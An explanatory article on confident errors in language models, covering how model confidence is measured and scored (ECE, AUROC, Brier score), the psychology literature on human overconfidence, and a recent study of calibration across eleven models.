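# Confident errors in language models: how they can be detected and how they compare with human overconfidence

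## What a confident wrong answer is and how confidence is scored

A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Psychologists have for decades studied people's tendency to make such errors, which they call overconfidence. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make them too. A model can invent a court ruling or a date of birth in the same tone it uses to state the boiling point of water. Whether these errors can be caught before anyone relies on them, and how much they resemble human overconfidence, depends first on how we define a model's confidence. There are at least three possible definitions, which often give different results.

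A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. No step in this loop checks whether the answer is true. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist, and the model spreads its probability over two hundred dates. The user still reads a single date, such as "She was born on 14 March", and can't tell from the answer that the model also gave probability to 199 others.

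A plausible false statement from a model is usually called a hallucination. Researchers disagree on whether a hallucination must also be confident. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that it must, because current models are so fluent that nearly everything they produce sounds plausible, and plausibility therefore doesn't distinguish hallucinations from other output. They count an answer as confident if it doesn't explicitly express doubt. Only 35% of the papers they audited define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, so one study's hallucination rate may include answers that another study would classify as admitted uncertainty.

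### Three readings of a model's confidence

Token probability is the probability a model assigned to its own answer, which anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can look up. Most answers run to several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36 = 0.6.

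Stated confidence needs no such access, because the user can ask the model for a number. Kim and Kang's prompt, for example, requests a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. Even when nobody asks, the wording of an answer can convey confidence. "It was 1911" and "I think it may have been 1911" give the same year, but the first gives readers the impression that they can trust it more.

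Language models can easily word the same answer with different degrees of confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) gave four models questions with the correct answers and asked them to express each answer at several levels of confidence. For a question about how old Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House, the wording ranged from a flat "20" to "there's a chance". The team also compared measures of confidence for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When a right answer and a wrong one were picked at random, the model's stated confidence number was higher for the right one about 73% of the time. The figure was 71% for a score based on token probabilities and 47% for tone, which is no better than chance. Instructing the model to hedge when uncertain raised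 the figure for tone only to 56%.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities agree only weakly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The correlation was 0.48 when both measures were averaged over whole tasks, but it averaged 0.135 across individual answers, which is the level at which people decide whether to trust a reply. Stated confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. In an experiment from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the model's internal activity just after the answer explained a further 38% of the variation in stated confidence after accounting for token probabilities.

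The token probability of an answer depends on the prompt that precedes it. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five small open models and four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the full prompt that had produced it. With the bare question, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the full prompt, they were overconfident in all 20. A report that a model is overconfident "by token probability" therefore means little unless it includes the prompt.

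Scoring confidence from tone also requires turning words into numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used human ratings to compile a dictionary of 115 phrases, with "toss-up" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. When applied to the 2024 model GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the dictionary's values separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance. Models may use the phrases consistently but mean something different by them than people do. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this by building a separate dictionary for each of 13 models. A phrase's value was the model's average confidence when using it, which they estimated from how far repeated answers agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the values were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions of the same kind and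 by 0.12 to 0.29 on other kinds of question. On those other kinds, the phrases' values were also so close together that many phrases hardly differed in meaning.

### One hundred answers

The scoring works the same way under each reading. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states one of two confidence levels each time.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 12 | 80% |
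| 60% | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| All answers | 72 | 28 | 72% |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 60% of the answers given with 60% confidence should be right. That is the case here, but only 80% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, the share of right answers. Here mean confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 and accuracy is 0.72, so overconfidence is 0.06. A negative result would be underconfidence.

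Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ w × |a − c|

The sum runs over the bins, where w is the bin's share of all answers, a is its accuracy and c is its mean confidence. The example gives 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.06. This equals the overconfidence only because no bin is underconfident. If the answers given with 60% confidence had been right 75% of the time, mean confidence would have matched accuracy and overconfidence would have been zero, but ECE would have been 0.12.

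Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call it resolution or metacognitive sensitivity. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. With 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, there are 72 × 28 = 2,016 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 48 × 16 = 768 of them, and 960 are ties, so AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62.

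The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (c − y)²

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. The average over all 100 answers is 0.198, and lower is better.

If the threshold for high confidence is 90%, 12 of the 28 wrong answers are confident errors. None of the four scores shows that count, though it is the number users have most reason to care about.

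Someone who gets the same 100 questions right and wrong but always reports 72%, their average accuracy, is perfectly calibrated. But their confidence can't be used to detect errors, because it is the same for every answer. Weather forecasters know this problem. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a forecast that repeats the historical average as "calibrated by construction". Such a forecast often lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are rarely close to 0% or 100%. Repairing the original model's calibration doesn't help detect errors either. Relabeling its 90% answers as 80% reduces ECE to zero, but the 12 errors still have the same confidence as the 48 right answers.

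| | Original (90% or 60%) | Relabelled (80% or 60%) | Constant (always 72%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.202 |

Detecting errors depends on discrimination. A user who discards the original model's 60% confidence answers cuts the error rate from 28% to 20% but loses 24 right answers. No cut-off removes the 12 confident errors without also removing the 48 right answers with the same confidence. Calibration matters instead for deciding how much to risk on an answer the user has already chosen to keep.

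### Scoring rules and the faults of ECE

The Brier score correctly ranks the overconfident model slightly above the perfectly calibrated constant. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. If the true chance of being right is p and the report is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is lowest only when q = p. Scoring by the absolute difference between report and outcome would instead reward exaggeration, because someone with an 80% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% and 0.20 for saying 100%.

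The example's Brier score also splits into three parts: 0.2016 for the difficulty of the questions, plus 0.006 for miscalibration, minus 0.0096 for discrimination. Difficulty is by far the largest part, which is why Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

ECE is not a proper scoring rule, since a model that is right 72% of the time can get a perfect score by giving every answer 72% confidence. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. A bin from 80% to 90% might hold 100 answers at 81% confidence, of which 89 are right, and 100 at 89% confidence, of which 81 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though each group's confidence is eight points from its accuracy and the more confident group is right less often. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning can hide errors in this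 way. Narrower bins reduce the problem but leave fewer answers in each, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that models tend to put most of their answers in the top few bins anyway.

Small samples push ECE upwards because it adds up absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins cannot offset one another. *V-ECE* (2026) observes that the result is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the model in the example had a 90% chance of being right on 60 questions and a 60% chance on the other 40, luck alone would give it an average ECE of about 0.043, so an ECE of 0.06 from 100 answers is weak evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 answers, luck would contribute only about 0.004.

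The choice of calibration measure may distort published comparisons less than the choice of prompt does. When Kim and Kang replaced the standard ten-bin ECE with three alternatives, the measured difference between stated confidence and token probability changed by at most 0.027 on average. Changing the text before the answer shifted it by 0.287.

AUROC has no bins, but it ignores the level of confidence, so subtracting 30 points from every confidence score in the example leaves it at 0.62. It also tends to shift with accuracy on the task. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, warn that a model or a person can appear better at judging their own answers merely because they got more of them right. This caveat applies to any comparison between people and models whose accuracy differs.

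### Missing knowledge and an unsettled world

Many questions have no single right answer, so low confidence doesn't always mean that a model lacks knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world itself, so no amount of training data improves on 50% for the toss of a fair coin. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. The first is which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks. The only right answer is insulin, so a model that gives varying answers is missing knowledge. The second is which medication a person should take for type 2 diabetes. Metformin, sulfonylureas and several others are all defensible, so a model may spread its answers over them without missing any knowledge.

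They write this as a sum. Let p* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's:

total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

H(p*), the entropy of the true distribution, measures how spread out the right answers are, and this is the aleatoric part. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, and this is the epistemic part. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, Tomov and colleagues use a reference distribution of 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that gives those names in those proportions has zero epistemic uncertainty, and the whole 0.63 is aleatoric. If the model gives the same 67–33 split on a question with a single right answer, the aleatoric part is zero, and the epistemic part is 0.40 if the majority answer is right and 1.11 if the minority answer is. The model's output is the same in all three cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that,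 in general, no calculation on the output distribution alone can determine which kind of uncertainty produced it.

Estimating uncertainty and detecting errors are different tasks. An uncertainty estimate describes the spread of a model's possible answers. An error detector must determine whether one particular answer is false, and it can use any helpful evidence, including documents the model never saw. The difference matters most when a model has learned something false. If it has learned a wrong date, for example, it gives that date every time with high probability, and a perfect estimate of its uncertainty would be close to zero. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) reports that uncertainty methods can often detect errors caused by thin knowledge or excessive randomness but struggle to detect those caused by false learned knowledge. Questions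 with several good answers lead to the opposite mistake, where a high uncertainty score flags a correct answer as an error. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), telling the detector which questions were ambiguous improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with AUROC reaching 0.904 on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

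## What laboratory studies show about human overconfidence

In the standard experiment on human overconfidence, people choose between two answers to a question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then state the probability that they chose correctly. Someone who is purely guessing should say 50%, so the scale runs from 50% to 100%. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) summarizes the typical results. People who say 70% are right about 60% of the time, and people who say 90% are right about 75% of the time. Answers that people call certain are wrong about one time in five, and people have been willing to bet money on those answers.

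Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran many of the early quizzes and published their main results in 1977. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes two nearly impossible tasks. Participants judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn a sketch, and whether a stock would rise or fall in the three weeks after a price chart ended. They were right 53% and 47% of the time, respectively, which is about chance, and their confidence showed no calibration at all. In a handwriting task, one group studied ten labelled samples of European and American handwriting and then classified 71% of new samples correctly. They were much better calibrated than a group that had studied unlabelled samples and got 51% right.

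Other experiments ask participants for a range, with a low figure that they think the true value has a 1% chance of falling below and a high figure that they think it has a 1% chance of exceeding. The truth should fall outside this 98% range 2% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa (1969), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, tried this with Harvard Business School students who knew the basics of decision analysis. In the groups they later trained, the truth fell outside 39% of the ranges given before training. If errors follow a bell curve, ranges that miss this often are little more than a third as wide as they should be. Another group was asked for 99.8% ranges and did no better, with the truth falling outside 40% of them.

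People can be overconfident even when they have relevant information. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, 31 people received historical data with each question, such as eight years of the consumer price index. The ranges they gave with 98% confidence still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they could have avoided every miss by copying the lowest and highest values on record.

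However, how overconfident people appear depends partly on how they are asked. In a 1975 experiment with small groups, people who gave the ends of a 98% range for a quantity missed the true value 34% of the time. Others gave the probability that the quantity exceeded a stated figure, and the 98% ranges implied by their answers missed only 5% of the time.

### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

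*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three things that researchers have called "overconfidence." Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, such as believing you got five questions right when you got three. Overplacement is overrating how well you did compared with other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, as when someone gives too narrow a range for an estimate. The two-choice quiz can't distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure that absinthe is a gemstone overrates both their score on that question and the accuracy of their belief.

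Moore and Healy therefore asked about scores on whole quizzes. Their 82 participants each took 18 ten-question quizzes, six easy, six medium and six hard. Participants assigned probabilities to the 11 possible scores, once for themselves and once for a randomly chosen earlier participant, and earned the most by reporting their honest beliefs. The table gives their beliefs after taking each quiz but before seeing their score. Overplacement is how far they thought they had beaten the other person, minus how far they actually had.

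| Quiz | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but underestimated how well they had done compared with others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed. The claim that people are "overconfident on hard tasks" may therefore hold for their estimates of their own scores but not for how they think they rank.

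Moore and Healy explain the reversal without assuming any wish to look good. People's estimates lie between what they expected beforehand and what they learned by taking the quiz:

estimate = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × evidence

The weight α that people give to their prior expectation is larger when the evidence is poorer, and people have poorer evidence about others than about themselves. Suppose someone expects everyone, including themselves, to score 5, and everyone scores 9. If α is 0.1 for themselves and 0.4 for others, they estimate their own score at 8.6 and other people's at 7.4. They underrate themselves but believe they scored higher than others. If everyone scores 1, the same weights give estimates of 1.4 and 2.6, so they overrate themselves but believe they scored lower than others.

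Overprecision didn't reverse as difficulty changed. Moore and Healy took the range of scores to which each person gave roughly 90% probability. The actual score fell inside that range 73% of the time overall, with 55% for predictions made before the quiz and about 85% for estimates made afterwards. Confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty, which their theory doesn't explain.

The best-known claim about who is overconfident, which concerns both estimation and placement, comes from Justin Kruger and David Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they ranked. The lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd, while the highest-scoring quarter placed themselves too low. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skill to do a task well and to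 notice when they have done it badly.

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that regression to the mean, together with people's general habit of rating themselves above average, would produce the same pattern. In an extreme case, nobody would have any insight into their rank and everyone would guess the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, would then overrate themselves by 52.5 points, and the top quarter would underrate themselves by 22.5. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though weak and strong performers were equally ignorant of their rank.

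Kruger and Dunning have some evidence that this objection doesn't cover. In their last study, a short lesson in logic led weak performers to lower their ratings of their performance on a test they had already taken. But Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman found in 2006 that on hard tasks, strong performers misjudged their rank more than weak ones did. That fits Moore and Healy's results, because when a task makes everyone guess a low rank, the people who do rank low will be closest. The gap between weak performers' estimated and actual percentiles is therefore poor evidence that they are especially bad at judging their own performance. A better test would compare how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in weak and strong performers.

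### The hard-easy effect and the part noise plays in it

In the two-choice quiz, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Across 16 of their experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. Accuracy and mean confidence were closely correlated, at 0.91. People lowered their confidence on harder tests, but by less than half as much as they should have.

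A straight line with a slope below one is enough to produce the effect. Suppose mean confidence is 0.45 + 0.4 × accuracy:

| Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 83% | −12 points |

The same person looks overconfident, calibrated or underconfident depending on which questions the experimenter picks. But the formula doesn't explain why the slope is so low. People may be insensitive to difficulty, or they may judge it well on average but report it with random error.

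In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data could yield overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on whether they grouped judgments by stated or actual probability. They reproduced both results with a model in which people report their true judgments with random error, and argued that such error is important.

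Random slips in reporting confidence can produce the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, even in someone with no bias. For example, a person might answer 100 hard questions, each with a 60% chance of being right, and 100 easy ones, each with a 90% chance. They know the right figure for every question, but a fifth of the time they report the other one by mistake. Of the 100 answers they report at 90%, 80 are easy and 20 are hard, so 72 + 12 = 84 are right, and they look overconfident at the top of the scale. When the answers are grouped by difficulty instead, their average confidence on the easy questions is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, below the 90% they get right, so they look underconfident. On the hard questions it is 66%, above the 60% they get right, so they look overconfident.

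But the person's average confidence over all 200 questions is 75%, which matches their accuracy. Symmetrical noise pulls confidence towards the middle without raising its average, so it can't explain overconfidence across a fair mix of questions.

In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) identified two more artefacts that contribute to the hard-easy effect. The first is that on a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can only err upwards, and someone who knows the answer can only err downwards. The second is that accuracy is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy. Suppose four people each have a true accuracy of 75% and report 75% confidence. If two score 80% and two score 70% by chance, the first pair will look underconfident and the second pair overconfident.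 When Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions and corrected for both artefacts, the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had partly guarded against luck of this kind. They built a hard test and an easy test from questions that earlier participants had answered, gave the hard one to 48 new people and the easy one to 45, and found the same pattern. The luck of particular participants therefore can't fully explain the pattern, though the choice of questions and the ends of the scale could still contribute. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) still call regression to the mean the most parsimonious explanation of the effect in people.

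Harvey (1997) objected in a review that researchers who call overconfidence a regression artefact seem to mean something quite different by the term from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 84% of the time, someone who relies on them is misled just as often whether the speaker is biased or merely noisy. The cause still matters for the remedy, because averaging several reports reduces noise but leaves a shared bias in place.

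### Tricky questions

Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that experimenters had created much of the overconfidence by their choice of questions. People often answer from cues that usually work. Someone asked which of two German cities is larger might choose the one with a team in the top football league. If that cue is right for 90% of all pairs of cities, 90% confidence is correct. But quiz writers like surprising answers. If they fill 30% of the quiz with pairs for which the cue is wrong, the same person, reasoning just as well, is right 70% of the time and looks overconfident by 20 percentage points. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned of "deceptive" items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew pairs of cities at random, overconfidence disappeared.

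Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that randomly drawn questions are also easier, so the hard-easy effect could account for the result. Several teams then found overconfidence on hard sets of questions and concluded that this refuted Gigerenzer. Juslin and colleagues, who had defended Gigerenzer's view in the 1990s, answered that the hard-easy effect was largely an artefact and so made a poor rebuttal. In their review, the difference in overconfidence between selected and representative questions was also larger than difficulty could explain.

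Gigerenzer's argument works well for averages in two-choice quizzes, but confident errors still occur. The person using the football cue is well calibrated over all pairs of cities, yet gives a wrong answer with 90% confidence whenever the cue is wrong.

### Where people's confidence comes from

People have to infer how likely they are to be right. The psychologist Asher Koriat distinguishes three kinds of cue they use, which Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) describe in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. Intrinsic cues are features of the task, such as how difficult a type of word is to memorise. Extrinsic cues are the conditions under which someone did the task, such as whether a word came at the end of a list, where people remember it better. Mnemonic cues come from the experience of answering, above all how easily the answer came to mind. Ease of recall is often a good guide because people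 tend to retrieve well-known facts quickly, but it misleads them when a falsehood is familiar.

Koriat's self-consistency account (2012) describes how people might turn such evidence into a degree of confidence. According to Steyvers and Peters, certainty arises from agreement among the candidate answers a person generates internally, much as researchers estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. On a two-choice question, the person brings a few considerations to mind, chooses the answer that most of them favour, and feels more confident the larger the majority.

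Suppose a person thinks of three considerations, each with a 70% chance of favouring the right answer, and goes with the majority. They will be right 78% of the time. All three considerations agree in 44% of the cases where the person is right but in only 12.5% of those where the person is wrong, so confidence is a useful sign of accuracy. On a tricky question, where each consideration has only a 30% chance of favouring the right answer, the person is wrong 78% of the time, and the considerations are far more likely to all agree when the answer is wrong than when it is right. Koriat found this reversal in people, who were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones on questions that most participants got wrong. If the account is correct, a person's confidence measures how consistently their knowledge favours one answer, and they can't tell from it that the knowledge itself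 is misleading.

Extra information can make overconfidence worse. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (Plous, 1993) describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study in four parts and questioned them after each. Their confidence rose with every part, but their accuracy hardly changed. By the end, more than 90% of them were overconfident.

### Who is well calibrated, and what helps

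Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. The United States Weather Bureau collected rain forecasts nationwide in 1967 and 1968. For the period just after each forecast, stated probabilities differed from the observed frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points. Allan Murphy, who studied these forecasters for years, attributed their calibration to their experience with probabilities. They make the same kind of judgment every day and soon learn whether it rained.

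The skill may not extend far beyond that routine. In a 1971 study, 28 participants in a weather-forecasting experiment estimated temperatures and rainfall up to five days ahead, and the 98% ranges implied by their answers missed the actual value 30% of the time. Professional experience is not always necessary for good calibration, either. In 1975 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth reported that 150 Israeli students with no training in probability had been remarkably well calibrated about what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and Russia.

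Political forecasters don't predict the same kind of event every day, as weather forecasters do. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether a unique event can have a probability. Still, in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agency IARPA began in 2011, volunteers who took a short course in probabilistic reasoning earned better Brier scores than volunteers who didn't.

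Feedback also improves calibration in the laboratory. In 1958 Pauline and Joe Adams had 14 people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their calibration after each of five sessions. The average gap between their confidence and accuracy fell by 48%, while it rose by 36% among six people who received no such feedback. Alpert and Raiffa's students improved after seeing their results and being advised to set their extreme values further apart, but their 98% ranges still missed the true value 23% of the time.

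Gains from calibration training don't always carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments each and found that nearly all the learning followed the first round of feedback. The training helped somewhat on several related tasks and not at all on two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

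Another remedy is to consider the opposite. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have already chosen. In one experiment, they asked participants to choose an answer and then write down a reason for or against it. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, but writing an opposing one made confidence more realistic. This result would be expected if people normally leave out opposing considerations when judging how confident to be.

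Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) point out in *Categorical Confidence* that few remedies for overconfidence have worked, and that the successful ones may simply have suggested to people which way to shift their answers. That could improve calibration without improving discrimination. An earlier study by Oskamp shows that calibration can improve through either lower confidence or higher accuracy. He had students judge from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. Calibration training lowered one group's average confidence from 78% to 74% and left their accuracy at 68%. Teaching other students a few diagnostic rules raised their accuracy from 67% to 73% and left their confidence at 78%.

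Expertise has similarly mixed effects on overconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set and were no better calibrated in their own field. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment were less overconfident than nonexperts overall, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the nonexperts.

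## How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

Early studies of calibration in language models got different results depending on how they measured confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that larger models' token probabilities matched their accuracy well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions were suitably formatted. They also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and the probability a model assigned to "true" helped predict whether the answer was right. Models trained to predict in advance whether they would know an answer also did well, but their predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. In 2023, Miao Xiong and colleagues instead asked models to state their confidence as a number and found them overconfident. More capable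 models did better but were still far from well calibrated.

### Eleven models and six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues, including the overconfidence researcher Don Moore, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in a preregistered study, meaning that they committed to their main analyses in advance. Five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six are ordinary chat models. Each model gave an answer and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was right. On multiple-choice questions, it gave a probability for every option, and the probability for the option it chose counted as its confidence.

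On average the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Averaging the study's detailed results over all the questions gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of nine points. The gap differs a great deal between sets of questions, as these averages for the 11 models show (the last column uses unrounded figures):

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
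|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 84% | 59% | +25 points |
| HaluEval | Judging answers that the researchers supplied | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% | −12 |

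If the researchers had used only the science questions and the reading passages, the same models would have come out underconfident.

In HaluEval, unlike the other tests, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false. They told each model that the answer was its own earlier one and asked how likely it was to be right. Accuracy was therefore 52% for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers 96% confidence on average, and its predecessor Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave them 60%. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot a false statement it is given, which is a different skill from doubting an answer it has just produced. Excluding HaluEval reduces the overall gap between confidence and accuracy from nine points to about six.

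On the logic puzzles, the models fell into two groups. Four of them (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5) got about 96% right, with a mean confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right, with a mean confidence of 78%. The average overconfidence of 25 points therefore doesn't fit any of the strong models and is too low for the weak ones as a group. Among the strong models, o3 was underconfident by 15 points on the puzzles and by 22 on the reading passages, and its confidence never exceeded its accuracy by more than two points on any set.

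Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that all 11 models had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses that contained hedges such as "maybe". These were too few to affect the averages, but dropping them removed cases where the response did express doubt.

The researchers had also planned to compare stated confidence with token probabilities. This was difficult because once a model has written out its reasoning and named an option, it assigns that option nearly all the probability when it reaches the answer, however poor the reasoning was. Among the three models with usable data, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

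### LifeEval

The question sets differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. One of its 808 questions describes an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the age at which he will die and states the probability that the guess is within five years of the truth. Other questions vary the sex, the minimum age and the margin, which can also be 1, 10 or 20 years. A sensible guess for a man who has already reached 80 will almost certainly fall within 20 years, but no guess is likely to fall within one year if only the man's sex is known.

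The researchers scored each guess with life tables from the US Social Security Administration. For a guess k and a margin r, the true probability of success is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that someone of the given sex who has reached the minimum age lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Suppose 60% of men alive at 25 reach 79, and 5% of those die before turning 80. The chance of dying at 79 is then 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. The chances for 80 and 81 are about the same, so a guess of 80 with a one-year margin has roughly a 9% chance of being right. An ordinary quiz would show only whether one particular man died at one of those ages.

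With a one-year margin, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability of success was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, their mean confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Because difficulty here comes from the life tables, lucky or unlucky answers can't produce the effect, as they can in the quizzes that Juslin and colleagues criticized.

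On average, the reasoning models' guesses succeeded 54.2% of the time and the chat models' guesses 52.8%, both close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would have achieved. The two groups differed much more in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

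Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. The coefficient is 0 if confidence falls in step with the chance of success and 1 if it doesn't fall at all. The chat models averaged 0.732 and the reasoning models 0.168. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, so its mean confidence of about 80% hardly changed with difficulty. Occasional random slips in reporting couldn't explain this. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient was only 0.053.

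Some of the reasoning models may have been recalling the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of recall in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of o3's, but in almost none from the two Claude reasoning models, so those two are fairer to compare with the chat models. On questions where the check found no evidence of recall, ECE was 0.037 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.071 for Claude Sonnet 4. Among the chat models, it was 0.270 for Claude Haiku 3 but 0.084 for GPT-4o, so the advantage of reasoning models is less clear than it appears from the group averages.

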